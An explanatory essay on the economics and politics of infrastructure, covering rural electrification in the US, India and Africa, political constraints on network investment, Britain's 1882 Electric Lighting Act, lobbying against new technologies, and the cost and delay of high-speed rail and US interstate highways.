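ESMAP estimates that supplying off-grid solar to 398 million people would cost $21 billion, or about $53 each. For a household of five, that is roughly $260, about a third of the cost of the cheapest grid connection in the Kenyan study. But a solar home system typically lasts about three years, while Lee and colleagues assume that a grid connection lasts 30, so a household using solar may well pay more over time and get less power.

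Even at these prices, most people without electricity need help paying for it. ESMAP estimates that only 22 per cent of unconnected households can afford the monthly payments for a basic solar home system. Public money has to cover about 60 per cent of the cost of mini-grid connections. In the Kenyan experiment, companies sold solar systems widely on credit, but only 14 per cent of households in the unsubsidised group ended up using one as their main source of light.

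## How governments electrified places the market left out

By 1930, about 85 per cent of nonfarm homes in the United States had electricity, but only about 10 per cent of farms did. Private power companies saw little profit in connecting the rest. A mile of line served 50 to 200 customers in a city and about three in the country, according to a 1925 General Electric publication quoted in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). The industry's trade association supervised an experiment that built lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

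### Loans, cooperatives and cheaper lines

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935. It lent money to organisations that would build lines and sell power to farms. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how a loan came about.

A group of farmers marked a proposed line on a county map and found out the wholesale price at which they could buy power. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) used this information to judge whether the line could pay for itself. The farmers then formed a cooperative, a non-profit company owned by its customers, and each risked only a five-dollar membership fee. The cooperative hired an engineer, obtained permission from landowners along the route and submitted a detailed plan. If the REA approved the plan, the cooperative borrowed for 25 years at about 3 per cent,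 half the usual rate for such loans, and repaid the money from its customers' bills. Separate five-year loans helped pay for wiring homes.

Private companies could borrow too, but few wanted to because the REA limited what they could charge, so 90 per cent of the money went to cooperatives. State law was often unclear about how to set up a power cooperative or who should regulate it, so the REA wrote a model bill, which 23 states had passed by 1940. Cooperatives often could not force landowners to accept a line, so any owner along the route could block a project. The REA supplied a standard procedure for winning owners' consent and had cooperatives put people from each locality on their boards, which made it easier to find absent owners.

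A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line to about 800 customers, or 3.2 customers per mile. That was hardly more than the density that had discouraged private companies. But REA engineers doubled the distance between poles and removed bulky hardware, which cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850. At this density, the line cost per customer fell from $625 to $266.

This saving was much larger than the subsidy in the loan. Kitchens and Fishback calculate that borrowing at 3 per cent instead of 5 was worth $43,389 on a typical loan, or about $54 per customer, while the cheaper line saved $359. The comparison understates the loans' effect, since many new cooperatives might not have found a private lender. But some of the fall in construction costs might have happened without the REA.

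The REA tried to make sure its loans would be repaid. Wholesale power accounted for about three-quarters of borrowers' spending, so the REA rejected projects whose suppliers charged too much and lent a few cooperatives money for their own diesel generators. It also approved borrowers' managers and trained their bookkeepers. At the end of 1942, fewer than 1 per cent of borrowers were behind on principal, and about 90 per cent of loans were ahead of schedule or already repaid.

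The share of US farms with electricity rose from 3 per cent in 1925 to 10 per cent in 1930 and over 90 per cent by 1950, according to Kitchens and Fishback. Lines financed by the Rural Electrification Administration had reached 956,000 farms by 1940, more than doubling the number with power in five years. Private companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that sold cheap power, also contributed.

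The repayment record suggests that private companies had been too pessimistic about farmers' demand. In a small trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, in the 1920s, farms used 50 per cent more electricity than the organisers had predicted. But the REA favoured places near the existing grid, where a line was more likely to cover its costs, so its record is weak evidence of whether lines to the remotest farms could have done the same.

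### What electricity did for American farms

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, using an equation that in simplified form is:

ln *Y*₁₉₄₀ − ln *Y*₁₉₃₀ = *α* + *β* × REA + controls

*Y* is an outcome such as farm output, and REA is the value of the loans a county received per farm. The controls include conditions before the programme, other federal spending in the 1930s, and distance to the nearest power station and transmission line. Counties with loans received an average of $77 per farm in 1967 dollars. At that level, *β* implies that output per farm was about 5 per cent higher in 1940 than it would have been without the loans, and land and buildings were worth nearly 5 per cent more. Infant mortality was about 4 per cent lower. The loans had little effect outside farming.

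Counties with energetic farmers might have attracted more loans and also grown faster even without them. Kitchens and Fishback tested whether the loans of the late 1930s were correlated with growth in the 1920s, before the REA existed, and found no correlation after adding controls. This makes it less likely that lasting differences between counties explain the link between loans and growth, but the test could miss differences that first appeared during the Depression.

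Lewis and Severnini studied 2,162 rural counties across the country as more than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960. They compared changes in counties that gained a much closer plant with changes in other counties of the same state. Rural demand is unlikely to have determined where the plants stood, because companies sited them mainly to reduce costs and serve cities, and a typical plant produced about ten times what the surrounding countryside could have used.

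They estimate that a typical farm would have been willing to give up $2,400 a year in 1990 dollars, or 24 per cent of its income, to have electricity. About 60 per cent of the benefit came from better living conditions at home and the rest from more productive farming. After the REA reduced costs, a mile of line cost less than $7,200, also in 1990 dollars. With four farms per mile, the line cost less than $1,800 per farm, which is less than one year's benefit but excludes wiring and appliances.

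The $2,400 figure is a large extrapolation. Being ten miles closer to a plant raised farmland values by 0.45 per cent and the share of farms with electricity by only 0.34 percentage points. Lewis and Severnini divided the effect on land values by the effect on electricity access to estimate what full electrification was worth. If a new plant also raised land values slightly in some other way, the division would multiply that error by almost 300.

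They also found that delay had lasting effects. Among counties that were much closer to a power plant by 1960, those where most of the improvement came in the 1930s had 15 per cent more people in 2000 than similar counties where it came later. Near cities, much of this growth seems to have come from suburbs. Some of it would probably have happened in another county otherwise, so the national benefit of connecting everyone earlier may have been smaller than these local gains.

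American households could also borrow through federal programmes to pay for wiring and appliances, whereas many households in the Kenyan experiment could not raise the price of a connection in time. Lewis and Severnini suggest that lack of credit may help explain why studies in poorer countries find much smaller benefits.

### India's village programme and the African shortfall

India began a much larger programme in 2005, when 57 per cent of its rural households had no grid connection. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) describes how local utilities surveyed their villages and state governments submitted a plan for each district, listing the equipment and connections every village needed. A national agency approved the plans and released the money. Households below the poverty line received free connections.

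By 2011 the programme had spent $5.45 billion and connected 17.5 million households, an average of about $310 per household, including some spending on upgrades to existing networks. India accounted for over 80 per cent of the world's new household grid connections between 2000 and 2016. Central and Southern Asia's share of all people without electricity fell from 36 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2024, according to *Tracking SDG 7*, a joint report by the IEA, IRENA, UNSD, World Bank and WHO.

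Electrification was much slower in sub-Saharan Africa, where the number of rural people without electricity rose from 376 million to 447 million over the same period. Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ethiopia now account for about a third of the 655 million people without electricity worldwide. Population growth is a large part of the difficulty. SEforALL (2026), an organisation that promotes energy access, reports that 89 million people worldwide gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million.

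The totals are also uncertain. The International Energy Agency (IEA), one of the five agencies, separately counted 730 million people without electricity in 2024, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. The difference of 75 million is more than six years' progress at the 2024 rate. The latest news is better. An IEA commentary by Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues (2026) is titled *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025*.

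The five agencies associate fast progress with careful planning, dedicated funds, capable regulators and targeted subsidies. One common method is a cross-subsidy, in which a utility charges some customers more than it costs to supply them and uses the surplus to charge poor households less. This works only if enough customers can pay the higher price and the utility can collect it. Otherwise each new connection adds to the utility's losses, which gives it a reason to ration power.

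India was also richer than many of the countries where large numbers of people still lack electricity. Burlig and Preonas identify 46 countries where less than 80 per cent of people had electricity in 2018. Twenty-eight of them, with about two-thirds of the group's population, were poorer that year than India had been in 2011. The contrast between India and sub-Saharan Africa therefore reflects differences in income as well as in how governments ran their programmes.

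### Connections that bring little change

The first wave of India's programme covered only villages with a neighbourhood of at least 300 people. Burlig and Preonas compared villages just above this threshold with otherwise very similar villages just below it. They also compared districts in the first wave with districts that received money later.

In first-wave districts, the programme connected about 14 per cent of the households that had lacked power and raised average use across all rural households by 4 kilowatt-hours a month. But three to five years later, people in villages near the threshold were not measurably better off. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 per cent in spending per person.

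They then estimated the return if every household in a village gained a connection. The return is the annual interest rate at which 20 years of benefits would just cover the cost. The cost per household below follows from their figures of 1.8 million rupees per village and 2,200 rupees per household, assuming five people per household.

| Village population | Cost per household | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
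| 300 | 32,200 rupees | 0% |
| 1,000 | 11,200 rupees | 13% |
| 2,000 | 6,700 rupees | 33% |

Larger villages share the fixed cost among more homes, and they also benefited more from the power. Newly connected households used about 73 kilowatt-hours a month in the larger villages, compared with 54 in the smaller ones. In villages of more than 3,000 people, the programme increased the number of firms by about 10 per cent. Burlig and Preonas found no such growth in small villages. A more reliable supply raised the estimated return from 33 to 75 per cent in villages of 2,000 people, but left it at 13 per cent in villages of 1,000.

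The returns in the table measure how much households valued electricity, based on how much they used and how they respond to its price. Evidence from household spending is much less precise for larger villages. The central estimate is that full electrification nearly doubled spending there, but the range of plausible values includes a substantial fall. It is therefore less certain that large villages gained a lot than that small ones gained little.

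Five years may be too short for people to buy appliances and start businesses, but evidence from Rwanda suggests that more time is not enough by itself. Masselus (2024) followed 41 rural communities for up to ten years after the grid reached them. Almost half the households still had no connection, and electricity use was low and had not grown.

### Where politicians send power

A government that can supply electricity must also decide who gets it. The political scientist Brian Min studied these decisions with satellite images of the earth at night. Min explains in *Power and the Vote* (2015) that American military satellites have photographed the whole earth every night since the early 1970s, typically between 7 and 10 in the evening. The images show where power is in use, whereas an official record may count a village as electrified because a line reaches it, even if the line usually carries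 no power.

Min counted the people living in places that stayed lit throughout the year. Democracies supplied power to 10 per cent more of their citizens than countries whose leaders faced no political competition, according to The University Record's *Democracy provides more electricity to world citizens*. The gap remained after he allowed for wealth, population and geography, but it may still reflect other differences between democracies and dictatorships. The images also miss electricity uses that produce no light, such as irrigation pumps.

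Comparisons within a country provide better evidence on political incentives. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, the state government controlled the production and distribution of power and rationed it through frequent cuts. Min (2009) set out to compare satellite images with official electricity records there over several elections. Min later studied special elections with Thushyanthan Baskaran and Yogesh Uppal. Indian states hold these elections when a seat falls vacant between general elections. A vacancy caused by a member's death has little to do with the local grid, so these elections come close to a natural experiment. They found that state governments supplied more electricity to constituencies holding special elections.

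The result suggests that some villages were dark because officials had sent the power elsewhere. A more capable utility would not necessarily have changed that choice. Extra power in one constituency before an election may also come from a neighbouring one, so it does not mean that the country as a whole has more.

### Separating state capacity from income

Researchers have to combine indirect signs of state capacity to compare it across countries. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman built an index of states' ability to raise revenue, keep order and administer policy for 1960 to 2015. They used about twenty indicators, including tax revenue and ratings of the civil service. Their statistical model treats capacity as an unobserved quantity that influences all the indicators, and estimates the value that best accounts for them.

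The World Bank's government effectiveness score is based on perceptions, combining surveys of households and firms with experts' ratings of public services, the civil service and the credibility of government policy. Some of these ratings cover infrastructure, so the score is a poor independent predictor of infrastructure quality. People may also assume that a rich country has an effective government.

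Both measures tend to rise with income. Suppose that a researcher measures capacity and income in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. Suppose also that capacity has no effect on electricity access, while one standard deviation more income raises access by 20 percentage points. A comparison that ignores income will find:

apparent effect of capacity = 0 + (20 × 0.8) = 16 percentage points

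Controlling for income removes this error only if the researcher measures income well. It also makes the estimate less precise, because it leaves 36 per cent of the variation in capacity. And if capable states make their countries richer, holding income constant leaves part of capacity's effect out of the estimate.

The American and Indian studies avoid the problem by comparing places within one country. Villages of 290 and 310 people in India had the same national government and similar incomes. But national state capacity hardly varies between the places compared, so these studies cannot measure its effect. They estimate the effects of loans, power plants or grid connections. Min's study of special elections likewise isolates the effect of a change in political incentives.

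Local officials carried out India's programme better in some districts than in others, and comparing those districts comes closer to testing state capacity. The programme reached at least 60 per cent of villages in 90 of the 130 first-wave districts that Burlig and Preonas examined. But competent officials were not assigned to districts at random, and better-run districts may also have been richer or easier to wire.

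The REA's experience partly separates the effect of customers' income from the effect of state capacity. Many of the farming areas it served had incomes comparable to those of developing countries today, but their government could borrow at about 3 per cent and hire engineers to redesign the lines. Local poverty therefore did not prevent electrification. However, that government could also draw on one of the world's richest economies. An equally competent administration in a poor country would have had to find the money elsewhere.

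## Political constraints on governments and private investment in networks

The Rural Electrification Administration depended on a government that could borrow cheaply and lend the money. A government that cannot do this has to persuade private investors to pay for its networks, and they will want to know how easily it could change the rules once they have invested. Policy vetoes make such changes harder, so vetoes may attract investment instead of slowing it.

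### The commitment problem

Suppose a power line costs $100 million to build and earns $10 million a year above its running costs for 30 years. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, those earnings are worth $124 million today, so the line is worth building. Once it is built, however, a government that wants to please voters can cut the permitted price until it only just covers the running costs. The owner will keep supplying power, because closing the line would not recover the $100 million.

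Investors can foresee this. Suppose that each year there is some chance the government will make such a cut, and that the cut is permanent.

| Chance of a cut each year | Value today of expected earnings | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $124 million | $24 million profit |
| 1% | $112 million | $12 million profit |
| 5% | $77 million | $23 million loss |

At 5 per cent nobody builds the line, so the government never gets the chance to break its promise.

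Economists call this a commitment problem. The government may want the line and intend to allow a fair price, but it cannot bind its successors, or even itself. Vetoes over policy changes make its promise easier to believe. Henisz (2002) argues in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment* that the problem also affects state-owned networks, because their managers have their own interests and face weak oversight, though the effect is smaller. This matters for his evidence because many governments ran their own telephone systems.

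### Measuring how hard it is to change policy

To test the argument, Henisz needed a measure of political constraints that covered more than 100 countries over more than a century. He treats a policy, such as the price that a power company may charge, as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The existing policy and each political actor's ideal policy are random points on the line. Every actor prefers policies closer to its ideal and can veto any change.

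A ruler who needs nobody's agreement can always choose their ideal policy, so the constraint is 0. With a one-chamber legislature, the line has three points: the existing policy (X), the executive's ideal (E) and the legislature's ideal (L). Three random points divide the line into quarters on average, so Henisz places them at ¼, ½ and ¾. They can fall in six orders, all equally likely.

| Order from left to right | Changes that both actors prefer to X | Constraint |
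|---|---|---|
| E, X, L or L, X, E | None | 1 |
| X, E, L or X, L, E | Anything between ¼ and ¾ | ½ |
| E, L, X or L, E, X | Anything between ¼ and ¾ | ½ |

When X is in the middle, the two actors want to move policy in opposite directions, and nothing changes. When the order is X, E, L, the executive's ideal is at ½, so it prefers any policy between ¼ and ¾ to the existing one. The legislature's ideal is at ¾, so it prefers anything above ¼. They agree on half the line, which leaves a constraint of 1 − ½ = ½. The average over all six orders is:

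(1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ½) / 6 = ⅔

In this model, a second chamber raises the constraint only from ⅔ to ⅘, so the first independent veto adds far more constraint than the next.

Henisz then adjusts for political parties, since a legislature that the ruling party controls may veto very little. He uses the probability *f* that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. For a single chamber, the score is ⅔ × *f* if the executive's party controls it and ⅔ × (1 − *f*) if the opposition does, because a divided opposition is less able to block the executive. In Guyana in 1990, the president's party held 42 of 53 seats, so *f* was about 0.35 and the adjustment lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.24.

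In the 1990s, Switzerland averaged 0.63 on Henisz's index of political constraints, the United States 0.59, Britain 0.32 and China 0. Singapore averaged only 0.04, yet private investors had little fear of its government, so governments can evidently earn investors' trust without strong political constraints. Henisz left courts and regional governments out of the index for lack of historical data, though both would matter to a company worried about government-imposed price cuts.

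### Telephones and electricity in more than 100 countries

Henisz first examined when each country began to use telephones and electricity. His model predicts the starting date from the country's region, whether it was a colony, and the number of years since the first country adopted the technology. Adding the political index reduced the average error in the predicted date from 16.3 to 13.1 years for telephones and from 9.2 to 7.6 years for electricity. The table gives the model's estimates for an African country that is not a colony.

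| Technology and years since first adoption anywhere | Chance of adoption with average constraints | Chance with constraints one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones, 10 years | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Telephones, 25 years | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Electricity, 10 years | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Electricity, 25 years | 25.8% | 43.7% |

These differences are large, but the test does not control for income. Rich countries were more likely to have parliaments and could also afford telephones sooner. Henisz had thousands of yearly records from before countries adopted each technology, but economic data for fewer than 300 of them, so he could not separate the effect of political constraints from that of wealth.

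Some of the dates are also doubtful. His data give 1896 as Britain's first year with electricity, but companies were supplying private houses in London by 1882, according to Bowers's *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry*. Thirteen countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have 1913 as their first year with telephones, probably because the statistics began then. If well-organised states kept records earlier, they will look like early adopters.

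Another problem is that Henisz kept the years after adoption in the sample, so a country that got telephones in 1890 still counts as an adopter in 1980, paired with its 1980 political score. A country that became democratic long after it adopted telephones can therefore strengthen the apparent link between political constraints and adoption.

His test of later growth is more convincing. It follows up to 129 countries for as many as 119 years and controls for income, worldwide changes from year to year, and permanent differences between countries. A rise of 0.25 in the index, roughly the gap between Britain and the United States in the 1990s, was associated with annual growth that was 0.2 percentage points faster for telephones per person and 0.4 points faster for electricity-generating capacity. Over fifty years this adds up to about 10 per cent more telephones and 20 per cent more generating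 capacity.

Those effects are small compared with the differences between countries, some of which had dozens of times as many telephones per person as others. The telephone result is also somewhat fragile. When Henisz assumed that economic growth had the same effect on telephones everywhere, the estimate halved and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. But Henisz regards his estimates as a lower bound, because they leave out any effect that political constraints have through income.

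*The Institutional Environment for Telecommunications Investment* (Henisz and Zelner, 2001) covers 147 countries from 1960 to 1994, a period with much better economic data. It too found that countries with stronger checks on the executive built telephone networks faster. For electricity, related work by Henisz and Zelner found a benefit only where industrial users competed strongly for political influence. Overall, the evidence supports a modest positive effect of policy vetoes on investment in networks, and gives little support to the idea that they generally hold networks back.

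### Britain's Electric Lighting Act

British investors in the 1880s knew that a later government might take their networks, because Parliament had written the terms into law. Under the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, a local authority could compel a company to sell its electricity system after 21 years. The price would cover the value of the plant but not the business's expected future profits. Supporters of the Act wanted to avoid the kind of monopolies that earlier parliaments had granted to gas and water companies.

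The bill originally set the limit at 15 years. Lord Salisbury, then in opposition, objected that the companies would bear all the risks while the public took the profits, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Another peer warned that installed machinery lost half its resale value within three weeks. The government replied that the companies were satisfied with the terms and that one of them was ready to make 95 applications.

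The length of the term matters greatly in the earlier example. Fifteen years of earnings at $10 million a year would be worth $91 million, less than the line cost to build. Twenty-one years would be worth $108 million, and forty-two years $135 million. Selling the plant would add to each figure, but not by much if buyers valued it as second-hand machinery. The incentive to invest also weakens as the term runs down, since a company that extends its network in year 15 of a 21-year term has only six years to recover the money.

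According to Hansard, by February 1888 the Board of Trade, the department in charge, had granted companies 59 provisional orders and five licences to supply electricity, and it knew of none in use. The Act had made permission cheaper to get, since a company that went to Parliament for its own law could spend £10,000 or £20,000. These companies already had permission, so something other than a project veto kept them from building.

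Parliament extended the term to 42 years in 1888, and electrification then began in earnest. The timing fits the commitment argument, but the delay had other causes, including cheap gas, a weak economy and a collapse in electrical companies' share prices in late 1882. In the 1888 debate, also in Hansard, a government spokesman said he did not know whether to blame the 21-year limit, competition from gas or technical difficulties.

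Historians blame the Act less than many people did at the time. *Shorting the Future?* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2020) used share prices to study the industry's turbulent launch in 1882 and found that regulation and competition from gas had no perceptible effect on it. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) covered the longer period up to 1888 and concluded that the Act did inhibit investment, though with important exceptions. Entrepreneurs alert to the possibilities of electricity could work within it. After the crash, companies also put more of their limited money into supplying customers than into developing equipment, so Britain had few capable electrical engineering firms when demand grew after 1888. Electrification remained slow and expensive even under the better terms.

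The Act was a reaction to the opposite mistake of promising companies too much. In 1888 Salisbury, by then prime minister, told the Lords that governments were still bound by promises that had let gas and water companies charge far too much. Investors had been right to trust those promises, and customers paid the high prices. A commitment that the government cannot break encourages investment, but how much it benefits the public depends on the original terms.

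### When incumbents lobby against a rival

The gas companies were the main opponents of the 1882 bill because they feared electricity would drive them out of lighting. Political constraints can protect a new network from the government, but the owner of an old technology may be able to use politics to keep the new network out.

Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, model political resistance to new technology as a bargain between an established producer and the legislature. The producer offers legislators money to regulate a technology that has not yet arrived. Its future makers cannot make a counter-offer because they are not yet in business. Regulation raises the new technology's costs, but in the model this only delays it, because the technology eventually becomes cheap enough to win anyway.

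Lobbying works only under two conditions. The new technology must be close enough to the old one that regulation can tip customers back towards the old one. If it is vastly better, they will switch regardless, and the producer has no reason to pay. The payment must also be worthwhile for both sides:

profit from the delay ≥ legislators' cost of passing the rule + their expected loss from being removed from office

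Effective courts make it harder for legislators to pass a rule in return for a bribe, and democratic elections make them more likely to lose office over it. Military rule reduces the electoral risk. A legislature that answers to nobody else can pass the rule more easily.

The model therefore predicts that these institutions affect diffusion only when a technology has a close predecessor. Comin and Hobijn tested this with 20 technologies in the same 23 industrial countries as their 2003 study. They sorted the technologies by how much each improved on its predecessor in its first few decades. The telegraph had no close predecessor, since it cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. Steamships had one, because even in 1893 they were only about 20 per cent faster than the best sailing ships. Freight railways had a close predecessor only in countries with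 canals.

Comin and Hobijn compared the effect of each institution on the two groups of technologies, controlling for income, schooling and electricity production. Unlike a simple comparison of countries, this helps separate the effect of institutions from any unmeasured reason that well-governed countries adopt everything faster, since that reason should affect both groups. They also checked whether the results held when they used only changes within each country over time.

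| Institution | Diffusion of technologies with a close predecessor, relative to others | Using only changes within countries |
|---|---|---|
| More democracy | Faster | Weaker and not significant |
| Military rule | Slower | Weaker and not significant |
| More flexible legislature | Slower | Still slower |
| More effective courts | Faster | No test possible |

All four results match the model, but they concern relative speed. In the main regression, more democratic countries were slower to adopt technologies without a close predecessor and about average for those with one. Democracy therefore did not speed up adoption of the threatened technologies in absolute terms. The result for courts is the least reliable, because Comin and Hobijn had only one score per country, from the early 1980s, and applied it to two centuries of data. They also had no direct measure of lobbying, so they inferred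 it from the pattern across technologies, which depends on classifying the technologies correctly. For example, they class the telephone as a close successor to the telegraph, although two people cannot hold a conversation by telegram.

The result for flexible legislatures is the most robust, but it is hard to reconcile with Henisz's findings. Comin and Hobijn give the highest score to legislatures that control taxation and can override the executive's veto. Henisz describes an effective legislature in nearly the same way and counts it as a constraint on government. Both studies include telephones, yet a strong legislature is associated with more investment in Henisz's data and with slower diffusion of threatened technologies in Comin and Hobijn's.

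The two findings can both be true. A strong legislature may stop the executive from seizing a telephone network and also pass laws that protect an older business from the network's competition. The samples also differ. Comin and Hobijn studied only countries that became rich, while many of Henisz's countries had no effective legislature for most of the period. A strong legislature also does not always help lobbyists. In later work on electricity, Henisz and Zelner found that veto points made politicians less sensitive to interest groups, presumably because a lobby has to win over several actors.

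### Chinese railways and Japanese telephones

Comin and Hobijn illustrate their argument with railways in nineteenth-century China. Boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping the government's rice tax by canal, stood to lose from trains. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits or insisted on Chinese-made parts. By the end of the century China had 829 kilometres of railway, while Spain had about 13 times as much and Portugal almost three times. Spain and Portugal had also been undemocratic for much of the period, but Comin and Hobijn class them as countries without navigable rivers, so they had no canal lobby to resist the railways. Belgium had many canals but a much more democratic government, and it built railways quickly.

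The comparison fits the model, but China was also much poorer than these countries, its government raised little tax, and many officials feared that railways would help foreign armies and traders. Any of these factors could have delayed construction even if China had had no canals.

Comin and Hobijn's other case is Japan, which had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s. A military-dominated government took over in 1932, and Japan lagged again until about 1960. Telegram use, which had been falling in France since 1920, stayed high in Japan throughout the 1930s. They attribute Japan's lag to restrictions on foreign investment that Japanese equipment makers had lobbied for once they had learned enough from their foreign partners.

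This case fits the model less well. The lobbyists wanted protection from foreign companies in their own industry, whereas in the model, producers of an old technology try to hold back a new one. Japan was also at war from 1937 to 1945 and had to rebuild afterwards, which would have slowed the spread of telephones under any political system.

Henisz scores the institutions of whole countries, as do Comin and Hobijn, and these scores can miss the rules that matter to a particular investor. Britain's average on Henisz's index rose only from 0.40 in the 1880s to 0.44 in the 1890s, although the 1888 amendment had doubled the time an electricity company could count on. The scores also leave out vetoes over individual projects, so they don't show whether a country let a company build a line within months or made it wait a decade.

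## Approvals, delay and cost in building railways

A railway builder needs permission from many people who have no say over national policy. High-speed track has to run nearly straight, so the builder cannot avoid every landowner who won't sell, and the route crosses roads, rivers, pipes and other railways owned by others. Any permit, land purchase or lawsuit can act as a project veto on the whole line, because trains need continuous track. In California, a dispute with the owner of an irrigation canal kept builders from finishing 400 feet of a 22.5-mile stretch of high-speed line, according to a federal review covered in California Insider's *Numerous Change Orders, Lack of Legal Power Have Delayed California High-Speed Rail*.

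### Ten approvals at 90 per cent

Suppose a line needs ten approvals, and each has a 90 per cent chance of coming on time. The chance that all ten do is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The line will be late about two times in three, even though every office involved is punctual nine times out of ten.

| Number of approvals | Chance all come on time if each is 90% likely | Chance all come on time if each is 99% likely |
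|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 45% |

About 80 organisations had the right to approve or permit some of the work on the first 119 miles of California's high-speed line, according to the California High-Speed Rail Authority's *2026 Revised Draft Business Plan* (2026).

The calculation assumes that the approvals are independent and that the line needs every one of them. Often the approvals are not independent. If all ten applications go to one understaffed office, they will tend to be all late or all on time, which raises the chance that all ten are on time to as much as 90 per cent. Approvals can also conflict. Moving the track away from one village may bring it closer to another, and the chance can then fall below 35 per cent. Whether an approval is necessary depends on the law. Where a government can force an owner to sell at a fair price, a refusal delays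 the builder and adds legal fees but cannot stop the line.

Applying for all ten approvals at once greatly shortens the wait, though the chance that they all come on time is still 35 per cent. Suppose each approval has a 90 per cent chance of taking 6 months and a 10 per cent chance of taking 18. Ten approvals in sequence take 72 months on average. If the builder applies for all ten together, it waits only for the slowest, which takes about 14 months on average. Builders can rarely apply for everything at once. An electricity company may not design new positions for its cables until the route is final, and if one objector gets the route moved, the builder may have to reapply for permits it already holds.

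The last owner to agree also has a strong bargaining position. If idle crews cost the railway $1 million a month, paying several times what a field is worth may be cheaper than spending six months in court.

### High-speed lines in five countries

China, where canal interests once helped hold back railways, had about 50,000 kilometres of high-speed line by the end of 2025. Spain has about 4,000 kilometres and Japan about 3,000. Californians voted in 2008 to borrow money for a line between San Francisco and Los Angeles, but no part of it has opened. Nor has any part of High Speed Two (HS2), the line from London to Birmingham that the British Parliament approved in 2017.

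Costs for the three finished lines below are approximate and in the prices of their time. Costs for the other two come from the California High-Speed Rail Authority and from *High Speed Two reset* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

| Line | Length | Cost per km | Years from approval to first service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Shanghai, China | 1,318 km | $26 million | 5 (2006 to 2011) |
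| Madrid–Barcelona, Spain | 621 km | $21 million | About 12, from the first works to completion in 2008 |
| Kanazawa–Tsuruga, Japan | 125 km | $90 million | 12 (2012 to 2024) |
| Merced–Bakersfield, California | 275 km | $130 million | 24 to 25 expected |
| London–Birmingham (HS2), Britain | 225 km | £414 million (about $550 million) | 19 to 23 expected |

The waiting times are only roughly comparable, because "approval" came at different stages. California voters approved borrowing in 2008, before the state had settled the route or finished its environmental reviews. Measured from the start of construction in 2015, California's wait would be 17 or 18 years.

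Inflation explains little of the difference in cost. Raising the Chinese and Spanish figures by half would still leave both below $40 million per kilometre. Terrain and land prices matter more for HS2, since over a fifth of the line is in tunnels and it ends at Euston in central London. But public spending at Euston is about £8 billion, less than a tenth of the total.

The Californian section crosses flat farmland, so difficult terrain does not explain its cost. The Japanese line appears cheaper even though it includes a tunnel nearly 20 kilometres long. Much of that difference is due to the weak yen. At an exchange rate that reflected local prices, the two would cost about the same per kilometre, but the Japanese builders had much harder ground to cross.

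World Bank economists estimated in 2019 that China typically built its fastest lines for $17 million to $21 million per kilometre. They credited standard designs and a steady flow of work as well as low wages. Spain also builds at low cost, but its wages are much closer to Britain's, so low wages explain less of its cost advantage.

A shortage of potential passengers doesn't explain California's slow progress either. The authority says the economy along the full route is about as large as the one between Tokyo and Osaka, and two to three times as large as the one between Paris and Marseille. Crowded land also makes a line harder to build, but the costs per kilometre above don't isolate that effect.

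By mid-2026 California had completed 81 of the first 119 miles of the structure that will carry the track. It plans to open the section between Merced and Bakersfield in 2032 or 2033. The project's inspector general has warned that the money could run out by the end of 2027, as KPBS (2026) reported. The authority's board was still approving environmental documents in late October 2026, and the final segment, from Bakersfield to Anaheim, would cost $50 billion, according to Welk (2026), in *Special Report*.

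The cost of the full Californian line depends heavily on what the state builds. An earlier draft of the authority's plan put the full 494 miles at $231 billion, according to Railway Age's *CHSRA Issues Draft 2026 Business Plan*. That is about $291 million per kilometre. The May 2026 plan's estimate is lower, at $126 billion or about $159 million per kilometre, partly because trains would use upgraded commuter tracks near Los Angeles.

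HS2 had cost £46.8 billion by the end of March 2026, including spending on an extension that the government cancelled in 2023. The Department for Transport expects the total to be between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. Trains should start running from the outskirts of London to Birmingham between 2036 and 2039, and from central London between 2040 and 2043. *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to restore the link from Birmingham to Manchester.

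### Interstate highways and "citizen voice"

The United States used to build transport links much more cheaply. Brooks and Liscow (2023) found in *Infrastructure Costs* that spending on each new mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. The increase remained when they allowed for the geographical obstacles they could observe, in case states had built the easy stretches first. Changes in the price of labour and materials explained little of the increase.

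Rising incomes and house prices account statistically for about half the increase. Richer residents may be willing to pay more for better roads and quieter neighbourhoods. But people were also getting richer before 1970, without the same effect on spending. Brooks and Liscow suggest that residents later gained ways to insist on what they wanted.

They call this "citizen voice", meaning ordinary people's power to influence government projects. It grew quickly around 1970, as new laws required environmental reviews and courts became more willing to hear objectors' lawsuits. The roads also changed in ways that fit this explanation. New interstates became more winding, and the length of bridge per mile of road rose from 0.02 miles in 1960 to 0.10 in the 1990s, according to Broadstreet's *Infrastructure Revolts*.

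In a 2019 version of the paper, quoted in Land Line's *'Citizen voices' cited in road costs rising threefold, study shows*, Brooks and Liscow thought citizen voice most likely raised spending through these more expensive routes and structures. If they are right, issuing permits faster would save less than its advocates hope, because most of the extra money went into construction.

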